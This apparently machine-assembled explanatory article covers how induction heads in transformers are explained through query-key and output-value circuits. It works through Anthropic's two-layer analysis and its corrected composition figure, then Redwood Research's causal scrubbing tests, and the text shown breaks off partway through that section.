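# Induction heads in transformers: how they are explained through queries, keys and values, and how much of their behaviour the explanations account for

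## What an induction head does and what it means to explain one

An induction head is a small component of a transformer, the kind of neural network behind almost all current language models. When text from earlier in the input starts to repeat, the head makes the model more likely to predict whatever came next the first time. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) named these components in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, after studying very small transformers at the AI company Anthropic. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out how a network's internal computation produces its output, have used them as a worked example ever since. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), uses induction heads as a case study in three chapters.

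### The behaviour

*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, a post from the research group Redwood Research, illustrates the usual explanation with the opening of the first Harry Potter novel. The text introduces Mr. Dursley, describes his job and appearance, and then reaches "Mrs. Durs". The right continuation is "ley". A model that had never seen the surname in training could still predict this, because "Dursley" appeared a few lines earlier.

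Language models receive text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. In this case the tokenizer cuts "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley". Call "urs" [A] and "ley" [B]. The input contains [A][B], then other material, then [A] again, and the model should predict [B]. The usual shorthand is [A][B]...[A] → [B]. At the second [A], an induction head attends to [B], the token just after the earlier copy of [A], and makes [B] more likely as the next token. (It is easy to get this slightly wrong. The head attends to the earlier "ley", one place further on than the earlier "urs".)

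A model can also predict the next token from general statistics about which tokens follow which, and induction adds to this ability. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, illustrate the difference with GPT-2. Given only the token "N", GPT-2 predicts common continuations such as "athan" or "ancy". Given "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", it is much more confident of "athan". The rule does not require names or even meaningful text. Elhage and colleagues observed induction heads attending to the right places in repeated sequences of random tokens. When the current token has not appeared earlier, the heads they studied attend to the first token of the input and contribute almost nothing.

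*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) defines induction heads by two properties, prefix matching (attending to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current one) and copying (raising the prediction of the attended token). The definition needs both because many transformer heads copy without matching any prefix. A head with both properties counts as an induction head whatever computation produces them, so a researcher can be quite sure of having found one and still be wrong about how it works. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) notes that induction heads are regular attention heads that acquire the mechanism during ordinary training.

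### From tokens to a loss

A transformer first turns each token into an embedding, a vector (a list of numbers) learned in training. Each position in the text then has a vector called the residual stream. Each layer reads this vector, computes something and adds the result back in. The residual stream at a position therefore equals the original embedding plus everything that earlier layers have added there.

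A standard layer contains several attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). The MLP transforms the vector at each position separately, so only the attention heads move information between positions. Researchers first analysed induction heads in models without MLPs, so the sum was short enough to write out in full.

After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into one number per vocabulary entry, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the results. Adding 1 to a token's logit multiplies its odds by about 2.7. The loss on a prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual next token, measured in nats. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 nats, 0.5 gives 0.69 and 0.1 gives 2.30. If an induction head raises the probability of the correct token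 "ley" from 10% to 50%, it reduces the loss on that token by 1.61 nats. Researchers usually report the average loss over many tokens.

### Queries, keys and values

Write xᵢ for the residual stream at position i. An attention head has four learned matrices, W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O. From the current position i it computes a query, and from every position j up to and including i it computes a key and a value:

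qᵢ = W_Q xᵢ,  kⱼ = W_K xⱼ,  vⱼ = W_V xⱼ

The match between the query and each key sets the attention weights, and the head then writes a weighted sum of values into the residual stream at position i:

a(i, j) = softmax over j of (qᵢ · kⱼ / √d)

output at i = W_O Σⱼ a(i, j) vⱼ

Here d is the length of the query and key vectors, often 64 or 128. The softmax is the same function as before, applied to positions instead of vocabulary entries, and it rewards a clear winner. If one position has a score of 5 and nine others have a score of 0, the first gets about 94% of the attention. (Models also rescale each vector before a head reads it. The formulas omit that step.)

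Roughly speaking, the query encodes what kind of position would count as a match, the key encodes what each position offers for matching, and the value is what the head carries away. But Elhage and colleagues noticed that the four matrices only ever work in pairs. Substituting the definitions of query, key and value gives

qᵢ · kⱼ = xᵢᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K) xⱼ

output at i = Σⱼ a(i, j) (W_O W_V) xⱼ

where the superscript T marks a transpose. The matrix W_Qᵀ W_K, the query-key or QK circuit, decides where the head attends. The matrix W_O W_V, the output-value or OV circuit, decides what the head writes once it attends there. Neither appears in the other's formula.

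Elhage and colleagues support the separation with a thought experiment. They imagine running an attention-only model once, recording every attention pattern, and then running it again with those patterns fixed. The second run doesn't use the QK circuits, and its logits are a linear function of the input tokens, so all the nonlinearity of attention comes from choosing where to attend.

According to *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024), an induction head's QK circuit directs attention to [B] and its OV circuit raises the logit of [B]. A head could do one without the other, for instance by attending to "ley" but writing an output that doesn't affect the logit of "ley".

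The OV half is fairly easy to imagine. A matrix that maps the embedding of "ley" to a vector favouring "ley" in the output is enough. The QK half is harder, because the query has to match a position based on the token one place to its left, rather than the token at that position.

### Why one layer is not enough

If the head is in the first layer, the residual stream at each position contains that token's embedding and perhaps some information about its position in the text. The head can easily attend from the second "urs" to the first because their embeddings match, but this doesn't help it predict "ley", since the value at the first "urs" carries only "urs". Information in these models flows from earlier positions to later ones, so nothing at the first "urs" can record that "ley" came after it.

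The head must attend to "ley" itself, but its score for "ley" depends only on the tokens "urs" and "ley" and their positions. Apart from any effect of position, a "ley" from "Bradley" would score the same as the one from "Dursley", because neither position yet contains information about the token before it. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* gives the same reason for needing two layers, which is that [B] and the second [A] start out with no shared information.

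A one-layer model can still do something that resembles induction. Elhage and colleagues describe such a model as an ensemble of skip-trigrams, which are learned rules of the form "if this token occurred earlier and that token is the current one, make a third more likely". With enough text about the Dursleys in training, the model could learn that "ley" earlier and "urs" now make "ley" likely. In the models they studied, some heads did this for words that the tokenizer splits in two, attending from "R" back to "Ralph" and then predicting "alph". But a one-layer model lacks a general rule that works for every pair of tokens, including pairs it has never seen together.

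Even the rules a head learns are imprecise. Its attention weight depends on the earlier and current tokens, and its effect on the output depends on the earlier and predicted tokens, but no term depends on all three. A single head that promotes both "keep ... in mind" and "keep ... at bay" must therefore also promote "keep ... in bay".

### The standard explanation

A second head in an earlier layer removes the obstacle. At every position, this previous-token head attends one place back and writes the identity of the token there into the residual stream. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) describes this step in terms of queries, keys and values. The head's query comes from the embedding of the current position, its key comes from the embedding of each earlier position, and the two match when the positions are one apart. The value is the embedding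 of the previous token. The residual stream at "ley" then holds both "ley" and the information that "urs" came before it.

The induction head is in a later layer. Let j be the position of the first "ley" and i the position of the second "urs". The query at i encodes "urs" and matches the key at j, which encodes "urs came before". The head therefore attends from i to j, picks up "ley" as the value and writes a vector that raises the logit of "ley". Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues describe this as the minimal version of the mechanism and note that more complex ones are possible.

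Put as claims about where the induction head gets its inputs, the standard explanation has three parts:

1. The query at the second [A] comes from the embedding of that token.
2. The key at [B] comes from the output of the previous-token head.
3. The value at [B] comes from the embedding of [B].

Each claim carries an unspoken "and from nothing else that matters". That is what makes them testable, and also what makes them easy to get wrong. Elhage and colleagues call the reading of one head's output by a later head composition, with a letter for the route: Q-composition through the query, K-composition through the key, V-composition through the value. In these terms the standard explanation allows K-composition with one earlier head and excludes the other two. (For their own small model, Elhage and colleagues checked this by computing composition scores from the weights.)

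There is decent evidence that training can produce the two kinds of head in the required order. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) follows the heads of a small model through training on a synthetic copying task. At step 120, before the loss drops, no head scores appreciably as either type. By step 200, when the loss has fallen, heads in the first layer attend to the previous token and heads in the second attend to the token after the earlier match. This supports the broad outline, in which one kind of head feeds the other, but leaves open whether the later heads also use information from elsewhere.

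The three claims can also be false of a head that still behaves like an induction head. Elhage and colleagues mention two-layer models with an early head that attends a little further back than the previous token, presumably so that later heads can match on more than one token of context. In the Dursley example, a later head might match on "D" and "urs" together. It would still be an induction head, and arguably a better one, but if its query drew on a record of the preceding "D", the first claim would be false, or at least incomplete.

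A more drastic alternative replaces the previous-token head. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* describes a version in which an early duplicate-token head matches the second [A] to the first and records the first one's position. The induction head builds its query from that position, shifted forward by one, and attends to the token there. The query then depends on an earlier head and the key depends on position, so the first two claims are both wrong, even though the model still predicts "ley".

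*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* reports evidence of this "pointer-arithmetic" mechanism in GPT-2. The illustrated walkthrough *Induction heads* explains that the mechanism requires the early head to carry positional information from one token to another. Some transformers supply that information only to queries and keys, never to the values that heads copy. The mechanism is impossible in these models unless the network somehow works out positions for itself, and the walkthrough's author knew of no evidence that this happens.

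### Testing and scoring an explanation

The residual stream is a sum, so an experimenter can separate it into its terms. To test the claim about the query, the experimenter runs the model on the Dursley passage, which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues call the reference input, and on some unrelated text, which they call the counterfactual input. The experimenter then computes the induction head's query from the embedding of "urs" in the reference input plus everything that earlier heads added to it in the counterfactual input, and leaves the key and the value unchanged. If the query depends only on the embedding, the model should still predict "ley". The same operation works for the key, for the value, and for all three at once.

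Swapping in activations from another text is one of several ways to remove a component's contribution. The general term is ablation, and Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), define the common forms by what takes the place of the component's output:

- Zero ablation puts in zero.
- Mean ablation puts in the component's average output over a set of texts.
- Resample ablation puts in the component's output on another text.

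In resample ablation, Li and Janson draw the other text independently at random. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes a version that pairs each input with its own counterfactual.

An experimenter can apply any of these to the parts that an explanation names or to everything else. Ablating the named parts shows whether they are necessary, that is, whether the behaviour collapses without them, while ablating the rest shows whether they are sufficient. Barez and colleagues measure necessity and sufficiency separately, and a set of components can do well on one and badly on the other. If two heads do the same job, for example, either one may be sufficient without being necessary. The mixed-input test of the query tests sufficiency, since it keeps what the explanation names and discards the rest.

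The behaviour rarely survives such a test untouched, so researchers need a scale. The usual one requires three losses on the same data: the loss of the full model, the loss of a damaged model (one in which, say, the induction heads receive nothing but unrelated text), and the loss of a model that keeps only the parts the explanation names. The fraction recovered is

(damaged loss − loss under the explanation) / (damaged loss − full loss)

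In an invented example, the full model has a loss of 2.0 nats, the damaged model 3.0, and the model restricted to the explanation 2.3. The damage raises the loss by 1.0 nats, and keeping the explained parts reduces that increase by 0.7 nats, so the score is 70%.

The score can fall below 0% or exceed 100%. If the restricted model had a loss of 3.2, higher than the damaged model's, the score would be −20%. If it had a loss of 1.9, the score would be 110%, which can happen when the discarded parts were hurting the predictions on that data. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues use a variant that averages the absolute change in loss on each token, so it can fall below 0% but cannot exceed 100%.

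The explanation that every part of the model matters scores exactly 100%, because it leaves the experimenter nothing to replace. A high score is therefore informative only in proportion to how much of the network the explanation let the experimenter discard. The score also depends on the choice of damaged model. If heavier damage had produced a loss of 5.0 instead of 3.0, the same restricted model, with its loss of 2.3, would score 90%.

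The fraction recovered compares three average losses. This makes it different from explained variance, a statistic used in regression, which is one minus the ratio of squared reconstruction error to total variance. Average losses can match even when the models' predictions differ. Suppose the full model has losses of 1.0 and 3.0 nats on two tokens, and the restricted model has losses of 3.0 and 1.0. Both average 2.0 nats, so the fraction recovered is 100%, although the two models' losses differ by 2 nats on each token.

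## Anthropic's two-layer model: reading the mechanism from the weights

The evidence for the standard explanation starts with a very small network. Elhage and colleagues trained transformers with attention heads but no MLPs, and found induction heads in one that had two layers. Their models typically had 12 heads per layer, with queries, keys and values of length 64, so the residual stream was 12 × 64 = 768 numbers long.

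A network this simple is almost entirely linear. Multiplying its weight matrices together turns the output into a sum with one term for each route from an input token to a logit. Elhage and colleagues call this path expansion, and used it to inspect each route separately, as one might inspect the coefficients of a large regression.

### The logits as a sum of paths

The algebra also needs the embedding matrix W_E, which turns a token into a vector, and the unembedding matrix W_U, which turns the final vector into logits. A network with no layers would compute W_U W_E, a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. Such a network has no access to other positions, so at best it can record which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

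An attention layer passes its input through unchanged and adds the outputs of its heads. Two layers in a row therefore multiply out like (1 + b)(1 + a) = 1 + a + b + ab. Let g stand for a first-layer head, h for a second-layer head, A for a head's table of attention weights, and W_OV for the product W_O W_V. With the attention weights fixed, the logits are the sum of

- the direct path: Id ⊗ W_U W_E
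- one term for each head in either layer: A(h) ⊗ W_U W_OV(h) W_E
- one term for each pair of heads: A(h)A(g) ⊗ W_U W_OV(h) W_OV(g) W_E

The factor to the left of ⊗ moves information between positions, and the factor to the right transforms the vector at each position. Id is the identity, meaning here that nothing moves. With 12 heads per layer, there are 1 + 24 + 144 = 169 terms.

The direct path can only contribute statistics about adjacent tokens. Each single-head term includes a table of how attending to a given token changes the logit of each possible output token. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the table has about 2.5 billion entries, but they are all computed from a product of matrices with an inner dimension of only 64.

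In a two-head term, a first-layer head carries information from one position to a second, and a second-layer head carries it on to a third. Elhage and colleagues call such a pair a virtual attention head. For example, two previous-token heads in successive layers together bring information from two places back. In an exercise from the Transformer Circuits Thread, the online series in which the paper appeared, the reader builds this by hand with heads that each copy four numbers. Together, the heads use seven-eighths of their capacity to copy from one place back and one-eighth to copy from two places back. A model can copy a little information from two places back without using a whole head for it.

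### Where the attention pattern comes from

This expansion takes the attention weights as given, but an induction head depends on those weights being right. So Elhage and colleagues expand the second layer's attention scores in the same way.

The vector that enters the second layer at position i is the token's embedding eᵢ plus the output o(i) of each first-layer head. Write W_QK for W_Qᵀ W_K. Leaving out the scaling by √d and the terms for position, the score that a second-layer head gives to position j from position i is

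(eᵢ + Σ o(i))ᵀ W_QK (eⱼ + Σ o(j))

This again multiplies out into four kinds of term. The first compares the two embeddings and is the only kind in a one-layer model. The second, called K-composition, compares the embedding at i with a first-layer head's output at j, so the earlier head contributes to the key. The third, called Q-composition, compares a first-layer head's output at i with the embedding at j, so the earlier head contributes to the query. The fourth compares first-layer head outputs at both positions. There are 13 possible sources for the query and 13 for the key, so the total is again 169, by coincidence.

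V-composition doesn't appear here because values don't affect where a head attends. It produces the two-head terms in the logits. Elhage and colleagues regard it as different in kind from Q- and K-composition, because moving information twice is still just moving information, and one can describe the pair as a single head. Q- and K-composition change the attention pattern itself, which no single combined head can reproduce.

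One K-composition term does the work in the standard explanation. Suppose the first-layer head always attends one place back. Its output at j is then W_OV(previous) applied to the embedding of the token at j − 1, and the term becomes

eᵢᵀ W_QK W_OV(previous) eⱼ₋₁

Elhage and colleagues write this as Id ⊗ A(previous) ⊗ W. Id means that the query uses the token at its own position, and A(previous) means that the key uses the token one place to the left of its position. W is the matrix W_Eᵀ W_QK W_OV(previous) W_E, which gives a score for each pair of tokens. If W has large entries where the two tokens are the same, the head attends to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current token.

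### Measuring composition

The algebra lists the routes that exist on paper. To find out which of them the trained model might be using, Elhage and colleagues computed a composition score for every pair of heads in the two layers. For K-composition it is

‖W_QK(h) W_OV(g)‖ / (‖W_QK(h)‖ ‖W_OV(g)‖)

The double bars denote the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the matrix's squared entries. For Q-composition the numerator uses the transpose of W_QK(h), and for V-composition it uses W_OV(h). The score is 0 if the later head reads none of the directions in which the earlier one writes. Dividing by the two norms keeps the score the same when all of a head's weights are doubled.

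Some overlap happens by chance, so a score needs to be compared with a chance level. Wang (2026) derives this level exactly in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, which extends the same score to every pair of components in models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. The square of the score is a weighted average of cos² θ, where θ is the angle between a direction the earlier component writes and a direction the later one reads, and the weights reflect how strongly each component uses each direction. If the orientations are random, the square averages 1/d, where d is here the number of dimensions in the residual stream. For 768 dimensions, this corresponds to a score of about 0.036. Elhage and colleagues estimated the chance level empirically, by averaging the scores of random matrices with the same shapes, and subtracted it.

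In the figure as first published, the only substantial composition was K-composition, and all of it involved one first-layer head. That head attended mainly to the previous token and, to a lesser extent, to the current token and the one two places back. The second-layer heads that read from it were the induction heads. Most of the other heads took part in no substantial composition, so one can treat them as extra skip-trigram heads like those in a one-layer model.

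### The correction

The figure was wrong, though, and the authors later published a correction. Their library for large matrices computed norms using a shortcut that swaps the order of two matrices, from AB to BA. The swap preserves the trace and the nonzero eigenvalues, so it is useful for computing those when one order gives a 64 × 64 matrix and the other gives one with 50,000 rows. But it does not preserve the Frobenius norm. For example, if A is a 2 × 2 matrix with a single 1 in the top right corner, and B is one with a single 1 in the top left, then AB is zero and BA is not.

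Because the library had the matrices in the wrong order, its score was high only when the later head's query drew on the same subspace as the data the earlier head had moved, which is narrower than composition in general. Induction requires this overlap, because the induction head's query has to be comparable with the data moved by the previous-token head. The faulty score therefore picked out induction very well and filtered out most other kinds of composition.

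In the corrected figure, K-composition with the previous-token head is as important as before, but there is more composition in total, and two of the induction heads also rely on a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens. The standard explanation excludes every source it doesn't name, so for those two heads it leaves out an input that appears substantial, judging by the model's weights. This input is either another important source for the key, besides the previous-token head, or another source for the query, besides the current token's embedding.

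The bug affected no other figure, so the checks described below still stand.

### Five tokens, worked through

In this example, the model has read the tokens D, urs, ley, D, urs. It is at position 5 and has to predict the next token. The previous-token head has already written into each position the identity of the token to its left. We use invented scores of 5 for a match between the query and a key, and 0 for anything else.

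| Position | Token | Token before it | Score from position 5 | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D | none | 0 | 0.007 |
| 2 | urs | D | 0 | 0.007 |
| 3 | ley | urs | 5 | 0.974 |
| 4 | D | ley | 0 | 0.007 |
| 5 | urs | D | 0 | 0.007 |

Only position 3 has "urs" before it. Since e⁵ is about 148.4, its share of the attention is 148.4 / (148.4 + 4), or roughly 0.97. Position 2 holds "urs", but this doesn't raise its score because its key encodes the previous token, "D".

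The head adds up the values in these proportions. If attending fully to a token would raise that token's logit by 4, the logit of "ley" rises by 0.974 × 4, or about 3.9. "D" and "urs" each occupy two of the other positions and gain about 0.05. Adding 3.9 to a logit multiplies the token's odds by about 49. If the rest of the model had given "ley" a probability of 10%, the head raises it to about 85%, and the loss falls from 2.30 nats to 0.17.

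In the real model, the previous-token head also attended a little to other positions. Suppose it puts 80% of its attention on the previous token and 10% each on the current token and the token two back. Position 3 then scores 4 instead of 5, and positions 2, 4 and 5 score about 0.5 each because their keys now contain a trace of "urs". Attention to "ley" drops to about 0.90, so the mechanism still works with a fair amount of blurring.

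A match needs a higher score in a longer text to get the same share of attention. Elhage and colleagues' models read up to 2,048 tokens, and if the other 2,047 tokens each score 0, a match needs a score of about 11.2 to get the same 0.97. In practice, the QK circuit has to score matches far above non-matches.

The worked example also shows why a gradient-based method, which measures how much the output responds to a very small change, can miss the previous-token head. Elhage and colleagues point out that the softmax is saturated when a head puts nearly all its attention on one position. An attention weight a changes with its own score at a rate of a(1 − a), which at a = 0.974 is about 0.025, a tenth of its maximum. A small change to the key at "ley" therefore has little effect, so the method assigns little importance to the "urs" before it, even though removing that "urs" entirely would destroy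 the match.

### Random tokens and eigenvalues

Elhage and colleagues first noticed the pattern in the attention on the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book. They avoided relying on this example because one famous paragraph can't show how a head behaves in general. Their stronger evidence is that the heads also worked on a sequence of tokens drawn uniformly at random from the vocabulary, which appeared three times in the input.

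This is probably the hardest input for this test. The training data contains nothing like it, and knowing which words go together doesn't help, so memorised skip-trigrams would fail. The result is strong evidence that the heads apply a general rule, but much weaker evidence about how they do it, since any other mechanism that finds the token after an earlier match would also pass.

A second test uses the weights. The standard explanation requires a table W that gives high scores to identical tokens, and an output table W_U W_OV W_E that raises the logit of whichever token the head attends to. Both matrices should roughly map each token to itself. Elhage and colleagues checked for this using the eigenvalues. A vector v is an eigenvector of a matrix M, with eigenvalue λ, if Mv = λv. If M is the output table and λ is positive, some combination of tokens raises the logits of that same combination.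 A matrix that copies should have mostly positive eigenvalues, whereas a random matrix has about as many negative as positive ones, and many complex ones.

Anthropic's researchers had already used eigenvalues to test for copying in a one-layer model, where 10 of 12 heads appeared to copy. In the two-layer model, they plotted every head by how positive its eigenvalues were for matching and for copying. All the induction heads fell in the extreme corner where both are high.

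The test seems informative and not circular, even though the authors had picked out these heads for their large K-composition. They argue that a large composition score does not determine the signs of the eigenvalues. The product of the two heads' matrices could be large and have mostly negative eigenvalues, or an even mixture of positive and negative ones. Nothing in the selection forced the output tables to be positive either.

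But it isn't proof. The reading notes *[Review] A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2026) go too far in claiming that positive eigenvalues arise here only if the head really runs the induction algorithm. Elhage and colleagues themselves warn that a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower the logits of some of the tokens it is supposed to copy. Here is a vocabulary of two tokens in which this happens. Each column lists what attending to one token does to both logits:

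| | Attend to token 1 | Attend to token 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on logit of token 1 | −1 | −3 |
| Effect on logit of token 2 | +2 | +4 |

The eigenvalues are 1 and 2, both positive. Yet attending to token 1 lowers its own logit and raises that of token 2. Positive eigenvalues guarantee copying only on average, because their sum equals the sum of the diagonal entries (here −1 + 4 = 3). Elhage and colleagues got similar results with other measures, such as the diagonal entries and how often a token raises its own logit more than any other token's, but they did not consider any of these a fully reliable definition of copying.

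### Removing terms that exist only in the equations

Elhage and colleagues had found no significant V-composition in the composition scores, so they set aside the two-head terms in the logits. But there are 144 of these terms, and their small effects could add up to a large one. To check, they needed to remove all of them at once and measure the change in loss.

No activation inside the network corresponds to a two-head term, so there is nothing to set to zero directly. Their solution runs the model several times and feeds the results of one run into the next. For two layers it goes like this:

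1. Run the model normally and save every attention pattern.
2. Run it again with the saved patterns. Save each head's output, but add zero to the residual stream in its place. Every head now receives only embeddings, and only the direct path reaches the logits. Record the loss.
3. Run it again with the saved patterns, this time adding the head outputs from run 2 to the residual stream. Those outputs came from bare embeddings, so the logits contain the direct path and all the single-head terms. Record the loss, and save the new outputs that the heads produce.
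4. Run it once more with the outputs from run 3. The second-layer heads computed these after the first layer had written to the residual stream, so the two-head terms are now present as well. With only two layers, this is the full model again.

The fall in loss from run 2 to run 3 is the marginal contribution of the single-head terms, and the fall from run 3 to run 4 is that of the two-head terms. Elhage and colleagues found that the two-head terms contributed little. When they divided the single-head terms by layer, the result suggested focusing on the second layer, where the induction heads are.

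This supports the third part of the standard explanation, that the value comes from the attended token's embedding. If induction heads depended heavily on values that earlier heads had prepared, removing all V-composition should have raised the loss noticeably. The support is somewhat indirect, though, because the loss is for the whole model on ordinary text, and a substantial effect on the few tokens where induction matters could look small in the average.

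The analysis cannot test the claims about the query and the key, because every run reuses the original attention patterns, which already include the effects of Q- and K-composition. Even in run 3, which omits all the two-head terms, an induction head attends to "ley" because a previous-token head contributed to that attention pattern in run 1. Elhage and colleagues mention that variants of the algorithm could isolate Q- or K-composition.

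### Other routes to the same behaviour

The pointer-arithmetic mechanism uses Q-composition to predict "ley" after the second "urs". The exercises from the Transformer Circuits Thread build this mechanism step by step.

The method depends on how a model represents position. A sinusoidal code stores position n as pairs of numbers, cos(αn) and sin(αn), with a different α for each pair. Each pair is a point on a circle, and moving one place forward in the text rotates the point by the angle α. A weight matrix can perform this rotation. If α is 30°, position 2 is at 60°, and a turn of 30° gives 90°, which is position 3. (It is also position 15, since the circle repeats after 12 steps. Models need several pairs with different angles to tell these apart.)

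In the five-token example, the first head attends from position 5 to an earlier token with the same content. Position 5 would match itself perfectly, so the head needs an extra term that lowers the score of its own position. It then attends to "urs" at position 2 and copies that token's position code, rather than its content, to position 5. The second head reads this code into its query and rotates it forward by one step, which gives the code for position 3. The key at position 3 is the code for that position, so the query and key match and the head copies "ley".

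A model's position encoding determines which routes it can use. GPT-2 adds position codes to the residual stream at the start, where heads can copy them, so pointer arithmetic is possible. Rotary encoding, a popular alternative, rules out pointer arithmetic because it supplies position only when a head compares queries with keys. K-composition with a previous-token head works under either encoding, because the previous-token head needs position only to decide where to attend, and it copies the token's content.

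Elhage and colleagues' models add sinusoidal position codes immediately before computing queries and keys, and never to the residual stream, so the architecture rules out the obvious route through Q-composition. This makes it less surprising that the model used K-composition, and the result doesn't show which route a model would learn if both were available. The walkthrough *Induction heads* says that the Q-composition version seems to form less easily, but gives this as an impression, not a measurement.

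Heads that match on more than one token extend the minimal mechanism, and no common position encoding prevents them. In an invented text with the tokens N, urs, ery, D, urs, ley, D, urs, both "ery" and "ley" follow "urs", so the minimal head scores each at 5 and divides its attention almost equally between them. A better head would also match the "D" and so favour "ley".

Elhage and colleagues describe another term in the attention score that could do this, A(previous) ⊗ A(two back) ⊗ W. The query carries the token before the current one, and the key carries the token two places before its own position. In the example, both are "D" when the head compares the last "urs" with "ley". If this second match adds 3, "ley" scores 8 and "ery" scores 5, so "ley" gets about 95% of the attention. The term uses the output of an earlier head in both the query and the key, so it combines Q- and K-composition.

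*Induction head circuits for longer sequences* describes a simpler version in a two-layer attention-only model, where an "averaging" head stores roughly the average of the last four or five tokens. Together with an induction head, it can predict the next token in repeated sequences of two to five tokens. The averaging head looks very much like the extra first-layer head in Elhage and colleagues' corrected figure, which attends to the last several tokens. The minimal mechanism may therefore be less typical than the textbook explanation suggests, even in two-layer models.

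### What the weights leave open

A composition score measures how well two heads could communicate, but not how often they do so on real text or whether doing so improves the model's predictions.

There is good evidence that this gap matters. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* applies a similar expansion to a one-layer transformer that also has an MLP, then measures how the resulting weights affect the loss. Both helpful and harmful weights appeared across the whole range of sizes. On the direct path, the largest weight from the token "IN" favours the continuation "utions", as if to complete a word, although "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data. Deleting the 70% of the expanded model's weights with the least effect on the output raised the loss by only 0.01 nats. Size isn't meaningless, since some large weights were very helpful, but it can't replace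 measuring what a weight does.

Elhage and colleagues showed that the two-layer model contains a K-composition term of the right form, that the term is large, and that its eigenvalues have the right sign. They also showed that the heads behave as expected if the term works as described. This is good evidence that the mechanism is real. But the minimal explanation keeps only one of the 169 terms in an induction head's attention score, and none of these checks measures how much of the head's effect on the loss would remain without the other 168. Some of those terms compare the current token with itself or its neighbours, and others involve the head that attends further back. They could matter in combination even if each is negligible on its own. Elhage and colleagues tested the two-head terms in the logits because of the same concern.

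To test how much of the induction heads' behaviour the explanation accounts for, researchers have to scramble the terms it leaves out, run the model and measure the loss. Redwood Research later did this for a two-layer attention-only model, and the simplest version of the explanation recovered 35% of the loss.

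## Redwood Research's causal scrubbing test: from 35% to 89% of the loss

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, published in December 2022, sets out a general procedure for scrambling everything an explanation leaves out. *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, applied it to the induction heads of a small language model. The standard explanation accounted for 35% of the loss, and five rounds of revision raised this to 89%.

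### How causal scrubbing works

Any explanation of a network implies that some changes to its activations should make no difference. In causal scrubbing, the experimenter makes all of these changes in the same run and then measures the loss.

This requires a precise form of the explanation, called a hypothesis, which has three parts:

- G, a graph of the model's actual computation. The experimenter may rewrite it, for instance by splitting a sum into its terms, as long as the output stays the same for every input.
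- I, a simpler graph that represents the proposed interpretation.
- c, a map that matches each node of I with a node of G. Any node of G without a partner in I counts as unimportant.

Redwood Research illustrates the idea with a model whose input includes three numbers. Under the hypothesis, activation A represents whether the first number is greater than 3, B represents whether the second is, and D represents whether at least one of them is. A further activation, C, doesn't matter, and neither does the third number. Suppose that the model is running on (5, 6, 7) and that another input in the dataset is (8, 0, 4). The hypothesis permits two kinds of swap:

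1. The experimenter can replace an important activation with its value on an equivalent input. A can take its value from the second input, because 5 and 8 are both greater than 3. So can D, because the answer is yes for both inputs. But B can't, because 6 is greater than 3 and 0 isn't.
2. The experimenter can replace anything unimportant with its value on any input at all. This applies to C, and also to the second and third numbers wherever they feed into A.

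The algorithm works backwards from the output. To compute D, it picks a random input that agrees with the original about D. To compute A for that new input, it picks another random input that agrees with the new one about A, and so on. One run can therefore combine activations from many inputs. In a test on a small transformer that classifies strings of brackets as balanced or unbalanced, a single run drew on as many as 51. The average loss over many such runs is the loss of the scrubbed model. (The replacements come from real inputs, not from zeros or averages, so that each activation keeps its usual range of values and loses only its connection with the input at hand.)

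A hypothesis determines which swaps the experimenter must not make. A more specific hypothesis rules out fewer swaps, so the scrubbed model has more opportunities to fail.

The induction experiments use a simplified version of this method. Their hypotheses specify which connections matter, but not what any component computes. All but the last use only the second kind of swap. The full algorithm would draw new inputs for different parts of the network, but Chan and colleagues pair each reference text with a single counterfactual text and keep the same pairs throughout. This makes the experiments easier to compare. It also makes the hypotheses less specific, because it permits fewer swaps than drawing the unimportant activations independently would, as the method's appendix, *Causal scrubbing*, explains.

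### The model and its heads

The model has two layers of eight attention heads each, no MLPs, and a residual stream 256 numbers long, a third as long as in Elhage and colleagues' models. It was trained on OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, and tested on held-out 300-token passages from the same collection. Like Elhage and colleagues' models, it never supplies position codes to values, which rules out the obvious version of pointer arithmetic.

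Chan and colleagues number layers and heads from zero, so head 1.5 is the sixth head in the second layer. They identified the relevant heads from their attention patterns. On the text "Mrs. Dursley, Mr. Dursley, Dudley Dursley", heads 1.5 and 1.6 behaved like induction heads, attending from "urs" to an earlier "ley". In the first layer, head 0.0 attended mostly to the previous token, but with exceptions that affect the scores. At "to" it attended partly to "to" itself, and at "Barcelona" it gave much of its attention to the marker that opens every text.

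Choosing heads by eye could miss an induction head, but that would mainly reduce the amount left to explain, because the other second-layer heads keep their real inputs in every experiment. The two chosen heads probably do other things besides induction, as Redwood Research acknowledges.

### Which predictions count

Induction heads can help little with most predictions in ordinary text, so Chan and colleagues measured the loss only after tokens on a whitelist. They chose these tokens by comparing two simple predictors that were independent of the model.

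The first predictor uses only P(B|A), the overall frequency with which token B follows token A. The second adjusts this for what has happened so far in the passage:

log-odds of B = log [P(B|A) / (1 − P(B|A))] + β(m − n)

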